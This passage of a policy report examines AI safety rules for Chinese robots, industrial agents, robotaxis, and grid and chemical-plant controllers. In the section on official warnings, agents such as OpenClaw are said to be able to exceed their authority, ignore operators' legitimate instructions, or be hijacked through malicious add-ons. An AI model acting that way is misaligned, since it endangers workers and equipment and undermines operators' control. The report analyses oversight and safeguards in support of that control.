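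Unitree handled this case much better than the one in 2025. It added the missing ownership check before Laflamme published, paid him at least 5,000 dollars, and cooperated with him in what he described as a close to ideal way. On 1 September it released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it himself. Repairing the central cloud service largely closed that route for every robot at once, an advantage over new firmware, which has to reach each robot separately.

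In February 2026 the disclosure group AHA! published a finding by Makris that an outsider could alter Unitree's firmware update files and the robots would still accept them as genuine. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the weakness appeared to affect the company's whole range, but nobody had publicly documented a way to get altered files into the update process. AHA! explained in its own *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) that it had not warned Unitree because of the company's past hostility. Laflamme's experience a few months later suggests that a warning would by then have been worthwhile.

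### Official warnings about AI agents in factories

An AI agent that misunderstands an instruction may act on it, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Chinese agencies began to warn about this in early 2026, when OpenClaw, a free agent that operates a computer in response to ordinary language, became popular. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks* reported MIIT's first warning, in February, that people were running the agent with inadequate security settings. On 10 March the national computer emergency response centre added that OpenClaw's default security settings were weak, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026).

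Two days later, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre issued the warning most relevant to physical equipment. According to the full text in Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026), companies were increasingly using OpenClaw in design, production and maintenance. The centre was most worried about companies that install it on the workstations operators and engineers use to run a plant. The agent needs extensive permissions to be useful there, and could then exceed its authority, ignore an operator's legitimate instructions and issue wrong commands. This might stop a production line, damage equipment or cause an accident.

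All of that can happen without an attacker, but the centre also described two risks that can involve one. First, malicious add-ons could steal technical drawings and passwords, or the agent might publish confidential process settings by mistake. Second, if a company leaves the agent's management page open to the internet, an intruder could use one of more than 80 known flaws to take control of the agent and use it to explore the rest of the company's network.

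The centre advised companies not to give OpenClaw system-level permissions without a security assessment and formal approval. It also told them to keep the agent in an isolated zone with no direct connection to the industrial control network. In effect, the centre wants companies to use this agent only for advice.

MIIT's vulnerability platform gave similar advice for general use, including granting the fewest possible permissions, keeping complete logs and requiring human approval for important operations, according to Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026). Its four examples are offices, software development and maintenance, personal assistants and financial trading, so the research centre's version is more useful to factory managers.

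Human approval works only if the person has time to think. An operator who receives 300 requests in an eight-hour shift has at most 96 seconds for each and will probably start approving them by habit. A company could let the AI agent make harmless changes within fixed limits and ask her to approve only the ten that matter.

These warnings apply to some agents more than others. Many of those in the flagship factories may be specialised tools with narrow permissions and no internet access. But agents other than OpenClaw can also have broad permissions, use unsafe add-ons and misread instructions. A supplier offering an agent for a control room should be able to list every command the agent can send and show what blocks any other command.

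### Tests, accusations and confirmed damage

The research centre warned of possible harm but did not report an accident. The Unitree tests proved that particular robots had a weakness but did not show that a criminal had used it. Mayoral-Vilches cites a survey of humanoid security whose authors, as of 2025, knew of no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid.

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the National Time Service Centre, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry said that damage to the centre could have disrupted communications, power supplies and transport. It did not report any such disruption, and the US government did not confirm the intrusion. Accusations like this are a different kind of evidence from security tests, because governments have intelligence that outside researchers lack but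 also have political reasons to publish an accusation or keep quiet.

In Ukraine, confirmed attacks cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers for several hours in December 2015 and disrupted the grid again a year later. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite both attacks as proof that an intruder can cause large-scale physical effects. Neither attack required AI, so a grid company that adds AI to its control rooms still has to deal with the older weaknesses.

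None of these researchers or agencies has confirmed a physical disruption in China caused by an attack on an AI system or an attack using one. Police described the Wuhan outage as a system failure, so it doesn't count. The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because if the cause of such a public failure can go undisclosed for months, an attack somewhere less visible, such as a chemical plant, could easily stay secret.

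### Dependence on a few suppliers

The best figures on supplier concentration come from the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining. Their plants run on distributed control systems, networks of computers that read the sensors and adjust the valves, pumps and heaters. The Hangzhou company SUPCON had 45.1 per cent of the Chinese market for these systems in 2025, its fifteenth year in first place, according to SUPCON (2026), which cites a market research firm for the share. The company also says it has installed more than 100,000 industrial control systems. Its share was 68.5 per cent in chemicals and 59.4 per cent in petrochemicals, according to the brokerage Cinda Securities (2026).

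Economists measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. In chemicals, SUPCON's 68.5% share alone contributes about 4,700 points, and US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The measure was designed to detect pricing power, but it is also a reasonable indicator of how far one software flaw could spread. But market share covers a single year's sales, and control systems can last 15 years or more, so SUPCON's share of the equipment now running may be quite different.

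SUPCON also leads the market for safety instrumented systems, with a 31.4 per cent share. These are separate systems that shut a plant down when pressure or temperature crosses a limit. A plant can buy its control and safety systems from the same company and still keep them independent, provided they don't share software, networks or passwords. If they share any of these, an intruder who gets into the controls may also be able to disable the system meant to prevent an explosion.

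SUPCON is now adding AI to its control systems. Its "Autonomous Operating Plant" connects an AI model trained on plant data to a new control system. SUPCON describes the result as a complete loop of identifying, assessing, deciding and executing, which could be closed-loop control, depending on how a plant sets it up. The company says the new control system is more secure than traditional ones because of its "zero trust" design. This generally means that each user and device has to prove its identity, even inside the plant's own network. The design is sensible, but an independent test would be more convincing than the manufacturer's description.

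Chinese policy favours domestic suppliers partly because a foreign government could cut off spare parts and updates or demand access to data. Buying from SUPCON reduces that risk, and because the company is based in Hangzhou, Chinese regulators can press it to fix a flaw more easily than they could a foreign supplier. But if most chemical plants buy from SUPCON, they will depend on that one company instead of on foreign ones. Foreign buyers of Unitree's robots face similar risks from relying on a Chinese supplier. The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use.

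There is less evidence on shared clouds and models, and counts of partnerships such as Alibaba Cloud's with state energy companies don't provide it. It would be more useful to know how many provincial control rooms would lose a function if a single cloud provider or model failed.

Subscriptions may increase dependence on a supplier. The 27 companies of the Xingfa chemicals group in Hubei now get all their industrial software from SUPCON by subscription, according to Cinda Securities. They should receive security fixes sooner than a plant that bought its software once and never updated it, but a faulty update could also reach all of them at once.

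## Rules for automated vehicles: standards, permits and liability

The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan ran on city permits, because China's national traffic law does not yet cover automated driving. A draft revision from August 2026 would address it, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*. For now, a company that wants to run driverless taxis must meet national technical standards, then get ministries to approve the car and a city to approve the service.

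### From national law to city permits

National laws outrank State Council regulations, and local legislation must conform to both, although special economic zones such as Shenzhen may adapt national laws and regulations within limits. Technical standards are a separate system. Companies may not make, import or sell products that do not meet a mandatory (GB) standard. A GB/T standard is a recommendation, but a city can make it binding in practice by making compliance a permit condition.

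*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* sets out this hierarchy and summarises dozens of city rules. Its compiler used several language models and warns that the guide is not authoritative, so a lawyer would check its details against the official texts.

Ministries approve vehicle models, and in November 2023 four of them opened a pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. According to the law firm Han Kun, the carmaker and the company that will operate the cars apply together, and a safety officer must sit in the driver's seat. The ministries' guide to the pilot also requires carmakers to have dedicated teams for functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates. MIIT announced the first approvals in December 2025, for two Level 3 models from Changan and Arcfox.

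Cities approve the service, usually in stages. In Shanghai, a company first tests its cars with only trained staff on board, then carries volunteers or goods, then runs a trial service, and then may apply for full commercial operation. Several cities let companies leave the driver's seat empty once they have enough experience, which the ministries' pilot does not allow.

### The standard for Level 3 and Level 4

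On 30 July 2026 China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking. MIIT will enforce it when carmakers apply for approval of a vehicle model, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European companies. Small delivery vans without a cab probably fall outside it, because cities treat them as a separate class of "functional driverless vehicle".

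To check compliance, assessors review how the carmaker manages safety, from design to cars already on the road. They then audit a safety dossier, often called a safety case, in which the carmaker argues that the system is safe enough and gives evidence for each claim. For example, the carmaker may claim that its car stops for pedestrians at night and cite sensor measurements and test results. An auditor would ask whether those tests included unlit streets and people in dark clothes.

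Finally, an independent laboratory tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Suppose it wants to know how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in front of it. Ten speeds, ten gaps, ten rates of braking and five road surfaces make 5,000 combinations. A simulator can run them all overnight. The laboratory can repeat perhaps 20 on the track to check whether the simulator's predictions match a real car's behaviour. Road tests add situations nobody thought to programme, but the tester cannot choose when they occur.

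The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. This is stricter than the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, but competence and attentiveness have to be defined in numbers. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, then with firm braking, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 24 metres, while one who takes a full second needs nearly 28. An automated car that hits this pedestrian therefore fails if it is compared with the first driver, but may pass if it is compared with the second. The standard's requirements for particular scenarios leave less room for dispute, but they cannot cover every situation on the road.

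Carmakers still choose the sensors, the software and the conditions in which the system may operate. A carmaker that limits its cars to dry weather in a single district has a much easier case to make than one that wants its cars to drive in Chongqing's fog.

The benchmark also compares one car with one driver, so a fleet could pass it comfortably and still stop all at once, as in Wuhan. Neither SESEC nor Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, mentions a minimum number of remote staff or a time limit for rescuing a stuck car. Recommended communications standards cover remote driving over 5G, including for robotaxis. But the authorities have suspended plans for national standards on robotaxi services and on training remote safety officers, so city rules matter most here.

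### Driver assistance and data recorders

Two other mandatory standards cover the cars most people will actually drive and the evidence that investigators will need after a crash.

| Standard | Covers | Main requirement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB 44497-2024 | Automated driving systems | Record operating and event data | 1 January 2026 |
| GB 47955-2026 | Level 2 driver assistance | Keep the driver engaged | 1 January 2027 |
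| GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 and Level 4 systems | Match a competent, attentive driver | 1 July 2027 |

The draft Level 2 standard requires drivers to stay actively engaged in driving, according to Xinhua's April report, *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026). In February, the Supreme People's Court had already made clear in five guiding cases that drivers who switch on assisted driving remain fully responsible, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026).

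Cheng reports that carmakers will have to fit Level 3 cars with a system that checks whether the driver is ready and able to take over, because the driver may stop watching the road. The check is essential because a driver who has fallen asleep cannot meet the legal duty to take over.

The data recorder can show whether the car or the person was driving. Rules in Xinjiang require a recorder that meets GB 44497 and stores at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash, which the company must keep for a year. Ninety seconds is enough to work out when a car detected a pedestrian, but the recording could miss an earlier sign of trouble, such as the hands-off warning several minutes before the fatal crash of a Level 2 Xiaomi car in Anhui.

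An in-car recorder also can't show what went wrong on a server. After an outage like Wuhan's, a hundred recorders might each show a lost connection, while the evidence of its cause would be in the operator's own computer logs. MIIT is drafting another mandatory standard, under which cars and company platforms would send data on safety events to a national supervision platform. This could give investigators a second copy of the data, but the drafting alone may take until 2028.

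### The draft traffic law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress began reviewing the revised Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026. The draft has 170 articles in nine chapters, according to Yang (2026), in *China proposes new safety rules for autonomous vehicles and electric bicycles*. Articles 95 to 103 deal with automated vehicles.

A car would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before it could be sold or imported. Owners could then use the automated function wherever it is designed to work, and the manufacturer would have to ensure that it can't switch on anywhere else. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible unless it could prove that the automated function did not contribute to the violation.

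Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) expects the revision to provide the national framework that large-scale commercial use needs. However, the term "manufacturer" fits robotaxis poorly, because one company often builds the car and another writes the driving software. If the software runs a red light, the police would send the penalty to the carmaker, which would have to recover the cost from its partner under their contract. This is simple for the police, and carmakers can protect themselves by negotiating better contracts, but they may have no way to correct the software.

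The Ministry of Public Security would organise safety assessments of automated functions, and the authorities could suspend a dangerous system or order a recall. Carmakers would also have to train owners and describe the system's limits truthfully.

The draft is not yet law. Public comment closed on 26 September, and the online guide still listed the revision as a first-reading draft on 21 November. No second reading has been reported since. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) predicts that the legislature will pass it after three reviews. The State Council would then have to write the detailed rules on insurance, and ministries would have to write those on testing, violations and delivery vans, so the practical effects could come later.

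### A driverless taxi hits a pedestrian

In an opinion on 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court told judges to apply the Civil Code and the existing traffic law when, for example, a pedestrian hit by a Level 4 taxi with nobody in the front seats claims for medical costs, disability and lost earnings. Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) describes the opinion as the court's first guidance specifically on AI disputes.

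If the taxi's side is at fault, its compulsory insurance pays first, up to 18,000 yuan for treatment and 180,000 yuan for disability. That leaves 1 million yuan unpaid. If the pedestrian did nothing wrong, the taxi's side owes all of this, and its commercial insurer will normally pay up to the policy limit. If she crossed on a red light and the court reduces the remaining amount by 30 per cent, the taxi's side owes 700,000 yuan.

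If the taxi's side was not at fault, compulsory insurance pays at most 19,800 yuan and the taxi's side owes no more than 10 per cent of the rest, about 118,000 yuan. Her total compensation falls from nearly 1.2 million yuan to about 138,000, so most of it depends on what "fault" means when nobody was driving.

Existing law was designed for human drivers. *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* (沈, 2024) separates the liability of the driver, as the person using the car, from that of its owner or manager. The operator of a driverless taxi fills both roles, so it is the obvious company to sue. A court might find fault if the taxi broke a traffic rule, a remote worker ignored an alarm, or the operator skipped maintenance. Fault would be harder to find if the software made a mistake that no rule describes.

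The pedestrian could instead sue the manufacturer or the seller for a defective product. She would generally have to show that the car was defective, but not that anyone was careless. Chinese product law excuses a manufacturer if science could not have revealed the defect when the product entered the market. A carmaker could use this defence for a rare error in a neural network. Her lawyer could reply that the company replaced the software last month, so the court should judge the company by what it knew then. If the operator has already paid her, it may try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

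The draft law would change little of this, because its rule on manufacturers covers traffic violations, not compensation. If the taxi had run a red light, the manufacturer would deal with the penalty, but the pedestrian would still seek compensation from the operator.

Either claim depends on the taxi's log. The pedestrian has a strong case if the log shows that the taxi detected her three seconds before impact but braked only in the last half second, though probably not if she stepped out from behind a bus half a second before impact. Under the court's opinion, judges may order manufacturers, sellers, operators and anyone else who controls the data to hand over a true and complete record when it is needed to establish the cause. The pedestrian can ask for such an order, but the judge decides whether it is necessary. The draft law would also let traffic police obtain the data during their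 investigation and would require the manufacturer or importer to cooperate, which would help people who can't afford a lawsuit.

Someone injured in an accident involving a Level 2 car would usually sue the driver first. If the driver's carelessness and a defect in the car together cause the injury, the victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Each pays according to its share of responsibility, or half each if a court can't determine the shares. The court also provided remedies for people misled about how automated a car is, for example by a salesperson who described Level 2 as "self-driving".

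### A hundred stopped cars under Shanghai's rules

Three Shanghai agencies issued operating rules in October 2026, about seven months after the Wuhan outage. If a driverless car on trial can't continue, it must carry out a minimal-risk response while a remote safety officer helps. If it still can't move, the company must send staff to the scene within 15 minutes of the failure. The consultation draft had allowed two hours.

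The guide describes the 15-minute rule as a deadline for dispatching staff, so a crew that leaves within 15 minutes but arrives much later might still comply. The rule applies to road tests and to demonstrations with volunteers or goods. The consultation draft left trial commercial services to separate rules, which Shanghai issued in 2022, so paying passengers may not have the same guarantee.

Shanghai requires one remote safety officer for each driverless car by default, but with approval an officer may watch up to three. A company could then run 100 cars with 34 officers. If all 100 cars stopped at once and an officer needed six minutes to get each one moving, 34 would be moving after six minutes, 68 after 12 and all 100 after 18. At the 15-minute deadline, 32 cars would still be stopped, and the company should already have sent crews to them. With one officer per car, all 100 would be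 moving after six minutes.

This assumes that the remote connection works. If the same fault has cut it off, none of the 34 officers can see the cars, and a crew has to visit each one. A crew that spends 20 minutes on each car, including travel, can clear three in an hour, so the company would need 34 crews to finish within the hour. Few companies would keep that many on standby for an event that may never happen.

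Backup connections may therefore matter more than the staffing ratio. Shanghai requires them for cars without a safety officer on board. The consultation draft also required cars to be able to change lanes during a minimal-risk response and to receive emergency instructions from traffic police.

The staffing rule is expensive on ordinary days. With one officer for every three cars, a company still employs a third as many people per shift as a taxi firm with one driver per car. If each car gets stuck once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 100 cars needs help once every ten hours, and its 34 officers have almost nothing to do. Companies can fairly argue for a looser ratio, but they should have to show how quickly they can clear the whole fleet from the road if the main connection fails.

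Shanghai also requires a company to suspend the activity immediately after a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag, or after an event with "major social impact". It must report to the city within 24 hours and provide an analysis within five days. An outage like Wuhan's would probably count because of its social impact, even though no injuries were reported. The guide mentions no duty to publish the analysis, so passengers may not get an explanation.

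### City trials and their supervisors

Local rules let officials respond to local conditions. Chongqing, a hilly city, requires carmakers to assess their systems on steep gradients, sharp bends, bridges and tunnels. Cities can also try different methods of supervision. Tianjin has proposed judging companies on crash rates, critical interventions and emergency response before letting them start commercial pilots. These measures would be a better test than distance driven alone.

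Distance requirements are often too low to show that a car is safe, though they can catch a badly faulty one. Several places require 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving before a car may carry passengers or goods. At 25 kilometres an hour, a car covers 1,000 kilometres in 40 hours. If it has no crashes in that time, the record rules out only crash rates above about three per 1,000 kilometres, which would be very high for a human driver.

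Jiangmen, in Guangdong, requires much more before a company may offer paid driverless rides. The company must have driven 200,000 kilometres in road tests and 100,000 in demonstrations, and carried 10,000 passengers. Its remote safety officers need 40 hours of training and 50 hours of practice. But much of that experience can come from other cities, whose streets may be very different.

Responsibility also varies by place. In Jiaxing, the owner or manager of a car is responsible for a traffic violation by its automated system, while the draft national law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible instead. Businesses also complain about the paperwork. In *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* (Lu, 2026), Sun Yin, chairman of a Shanghai company, called for clear operating rules and a single office for approvals and oversight. Shanghai has gone some way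 towards this by simplifying applications from companies that have already qualified elsewhere.

Testing cars in a few cities first should limit the harm from a bad system, but less so when the cars in all those cities run the same software. A weakness discovered in Wuhan may exist in Guangzhou too, so Guangzhou's officials need to hear about it quickly. The central government's permit freeze was a crude way to deal with this shared risk. On 25 May, during the freeze, Shenzhen revised its law to open the way for driverless taxis across the city, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026).

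Cities also want the industry to grow. In Shanghai, the same commission leads the permit group and plans the industry's development. In January 2026 it and its two partner agencies published an action plan with targets for 2027, including more than 6 million passenger trips and 2,000 square kilometres open to automated vehicles. Suspending a large operator for two months makes it harder for officials to meet their own targets.

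This conflict doesn't always produce weak rules. The same three agencies cut the deadline for sending staff from two hours to 15 minutes. Officials who want the industry to succeed also have reason to fear another incident like the one in Wuhan. But enforcing a strict rule against a local company that the city has promoted for years is harder than writing one.

A separate body could investigate serious failures while cities continue to issue permits. Under the draft law, the Ministry of Public Security would organise the national safety assessments, and the police have less to gain from robotaxi growth than an industry commission. But the ministry is also one of the nine agencies behind the national plan for large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030.

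## Rules for AI in grids, factories and other infrastructure

China has no general AI law, although the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Automated cars will have a mandatory national standard from July 2027, but there is no equivalent for an AI controller in a substation or a chemical plant. Companies that run such controllers must follow general laws on industrial safety, cybersecurity and the power grid. Several newer documents deal with AI directly, but most are guidance.

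### Duties that apply with or without AI

The Work Safety Law, last revised in 2021, makes the head of a company responsible for its safety. A company that adopts new technology must understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and train its staff. It may not switch off alarms or protective equipment that directly affect safety, or tamper with their data.

An AI controller is clearly new technology, but the law does not specify which tests, or how many, a company must run to understand it. One company might run the model alongside its old controller for six months and another for a weekend, and both could claim to have complied.

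Chemical plants face stricter rules. Anyone who builds or expands a plant that makes or stores dangerous substances needs a safety assessment and an official review of the design. The most hazardous sites that hold toxic or liquefied gases must also have a safety instrumented system that can shut the plant down independently of the AI. This requirement is probably the best legal protection against a bad AI controller. But a software upgrade at an existing plant may not count as a new project, in which case officials might never review the controller.

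The State Council's 2021 regulation on critical information infrastructure covers networks whose failure would seriously harm national security, the economy or the public, in sectors such as energy, transport and water. Sector regulators decide which systems qualify and notify the operators, but do not publish a list. Operators must vet key staff, test network security and assess risks at least once a year, and report serious incidents.

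The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan if such a system loses its main function. It also requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. Its new article on AI mostly commits the state to support research, improve ethical rules and strengthen safety supervision. The article gives companies that run AI controllers no specific new duty.

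These cybersecurity rules address only part of the problem. A security test may find that an intruder could change a controller's voltage target, but it may miss that the model itself picks a dangerous target when a sensor freezes.

The 1993 regulation on grid dispatch requires power stations and substations to follow the instructions of a trained and certified dispatcher. Staff who think an instruction would endanger people or equipment must tell the dispatcher at once. This safeguard depends on people giving and receiving the instructions, because nobody has time to object if one program sends a command and another carries it out within 20 milliseconds.

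NDRC rules in force since January 2025 also require power companies to separate their control networks from their office networks with one-way devices. A forecasting model on the office side can read data from the control side but can't send commands back by the same route. To turn it into a closed-loop controller, engineers would have to install it inside the control zone or use a separate, restricted path, so changing a software setting would not be enough.

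For factories, MIIT's 2024 guide to industrial control security recommends a risk assessment before a new or upgraded control system goes live. Like the laws on networks, it is mainly about cybersecurity.

### What the AI documents add

The safety clauses of the AI Plus opinions, such as those on risk monitoring and emergency response, set tasks for officials but create no offences for companies. *陸「人工智能＋行動」階段性路線出爐 2035年要邁入智能經濟和社會* (魏, 2025) lists safety among the programme's eight supporting capabilities.

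The energy plan is similarly vague about safety. The NDRC and National Energy Administration asked for research on making models secure and explainable. They told local authorities and central state companies to "explore" a security governance system, and proposed exploring evaluation indicators and a testing platform for the industry. They also used "explore" for AI in dispatch control, so both the use and its safeguards were exploratory in 2025. The plan has numerical targets for models, demonstrations and technical standards, but none for safety.

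The most detailed document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which warns that risks in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world as AI moves from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published it on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

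TC260 sorts risks into five levels and treats agents and embodied AI as separate categories, according to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews. TC260 advises companies to give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, require human approval for high-risk operations, and revoke an agent's credentials when they retire it. Human approval of each operation would suit an agent that proposes a new furnace temperature every hour, but a controller that has to act within a second would need limits that a person has approved in advance.

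The framework is guidance, so a plant manager can't yet break the law just by ignoring it. OhmyNews expects the framework's ideas to pass into national standards, then industry rules and finally company practice. A recommendation could become binding at any of those stages. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks and ways to reduce them.

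MIIT and its partners are writing many of the standards. Vice minister Xin Guobin said in August 2026 that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards and was organising AI ethics reviews in several cities, Xinhua reported. The total doesn't show how many are mandatory or concern physical equipment. The national standard system for humanoid robots also covers safety and ethics, according to TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026).

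National rules from 2023 require outside experts to check an ethics committee's review of certain research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. This seems to cover an AI controller for a reactor. But the review concerns research and development, so it may take place before anyone knows which plant will use the system.

The policy on AI agents that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued on 8 May 2026 is the clearest on human control. Under the policy, users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say, and developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The article also reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls the policy significant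 because earlier regulation had focused mainly on generative AI, content and data.

On 9 October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "secure, reliable and controllable", according to National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*. Their guidelines did not define "controllable" or require a person to approve an AI's actions. The guidelines also make officials accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. This accountability could discourage a city from buying a useless system, but it wouldn't stop the city from buying an unsafe system that is profitable.

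| Document | Status | Main point for an AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Work Safety Law (revised 2021) | Binding | Understand new technology and train staff |
| Critical information infrastructure regulation (2021) | Binding on designated operators | Test security every year and report serious incidents |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended from 2026) | Binding | Keep logs, with higher fines for failures |
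| Grid dispatch and control-network rules | Binding | Use certified dispatchers and separate networks |
| Ethics review rules (2023) | Binding, on trial | Expert check of some research on autonomous systems |
| Industrial control security guide (2024) | Guidance | Assess risks before a system goes live |
| AI Plus opinions and energy plan (2025) | Policy guidance | Develop safety monitoring, standards and tests |
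| AI agent policy (May 2026) | Policy guidance | Leave the final decision to the user |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Get human approval for high-risk operations |
| Central Committee and State Council opinions (October 2026) | Policy guidance | Monitor risks and prepare for emergencies |

### An AI controller shuts down a chemical plant

Suppose an AI controller increases the flow of raw material into a reactor to raise output. The reactor overheats and the independent safety system shuts the plant down. Nobody is hurt and the equipment survives, but the company loses 6 million yuan of production.

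The company's own managers probably approved the controller. Officials may have reviewed the plant's original design and licensed it to operate, but they are unlikely to have approved a particular version of the model. A recommended guideline on chemical process safety advises companies to assess the risks of such a change before making it. No law required a specific test of how the model behaves when, for example, a temperature sensor fails.

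The company may not have to report the shutdown as an accident. The national accident rules cover events that cause death, injury or direct economic loss, and the usual method of calculating losses treats lost production as indirect. Local officials may ask for more. The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents could also apply, because they cover software defects as well as attacks. If the incident is serious enough, an operator of critical information infrastructure has one hour to report it, and most other companies have four.

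But if the overheated reactor bursts a pipe and causes 2 million yuan of damage, the company must tell the county authorities within an hour. The county government is responsible for investigating the accident, but it may let the company do so if nobody was hurt.

If three people die, the city government investigates and normally has 60 days to submit a report, which the authorities must publish. Within a year of approving the report, they must also check whether the company and others have made the required changes, and publish the result. The public can therefore learn a lot about a fatal accident without learning anything about an earlier shutdown that had the same cause.

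The same problem occurs on a larger scale with power lines. Suppose an AI controller cuts off a feeder line serving 3,000 customers in an ordinary city with a million customers. The power accident rules generally apply in such a city once 30 per cent of customers or 20 per cent of demand is lost, and this feeder serves only 0.3 per cent of customers. The same fault would have to cut off 100 such feeders together to reach the customer threshold. The first small failure would have been the most useful warning, but the accident rules wouldn't have required anyone to report it.

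### Tests, overrides, reports, audits and updates

China could require tests of AI controllers, much as it will for automated cars. A voltage controller could first spend a summer and a winter peak only making recommendations, while an independent laboratory tested it in simulations of broken sensors and overloaded lines. The industry testing platform in the energy plan could do this work, but only a binding rule would make every company use it.

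Chinese specialists acknowledge that testing is a weak point. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) warns that AI safety is becoming harder to test and that traditional management does not suit it well. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC centre, said that compliance testing was incomplete and that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards.

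Human override also requires a workable alternative to the AI, as well as the right to make the final decision. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, describes two hypothetical hospitals. One has a committee that can suspend an AI system but no safe way to work without it. The other could easily switch to another system, but nobody is obliged to consider a complaint. A chemical plant could have either problem, so its operators need both the authority to switch off the AI and a conventional controller that they have recently practised using.

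Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, argues for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and spare capacity in AI systems generally. These measures would be particularly useful where a controller acts too fast for a person to approve each action. For example, a company could limit each change in reactor flow to 2 per cent and have a separate device enforce the limit.

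Incident reporting is weakest for failures that do no immediate harm. If the same controller causes one harmless shutdown a year at each of 50 plants, every manager may see an isolated fault, but a regulator that received all 50 reports would see a pattern. The regulator could publish the controller's version, the conditions, the error and the fix, which would be enough for other plants to check their own systems, and it wouldn't have to publish trade secrets.

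TC260's approach to auditing combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, quoted by 央广网. The design is sensible, but the framework can't force a company to hire an auditor. China also hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Outlook India. Outside researchers can't probe critical information infrastructure for weaknesses without official approval or the operator's permission. This restriction is reasonable for a live power grid, but it rules out the kind of uninvited testing that exposed flaws in Unitree's robots.

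Model updates can make an earlier approval worthless. Suppose a company tests version 1 for 90 days while the supplier releases a new version every month. By the end of the test, the supplier has released version 4. If the company installs it immediately, it will be running a model it has not tested. It could instead keep version 1 until version 4 has passed the same tests. Current Chinese rules leave most companies to arrange this themselves.

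State Council guidelines call for an assessment of the effect on employment before the deployment of some AI projects that could significantly affect jobs, according to Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*. The guidelines also give priority to AI in hazardous work. Officials could review the system's safety test results at the same time as the employment assessment.

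### The same controller in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller that protects a grid from dangerous voltages would probably qualify, but one that only reduces energy losses might not, unless its failure could endanger people or property. The list does not include chemical plants, though AI in some of their equipment may fall under separate product rules.

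Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider must assess whether it complies with the Act, document how it works and register it. The company that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it. If a manufacturer or utility uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, it can become responsible for the provider's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

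The Act addresses several of the gaps in the Chinese rules. Providers must design systems so that people can override or stop them, and must report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned and assessed at the start do not.

The EU approach also has limits. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure can generally assess their own systems, and they register them with national authorities instead of in the public database. The duties for these systems start only in December 2027, and systems already in service by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. For now, the EU's written rules are more specific, but neither side has operating experience showing that its approach works better.

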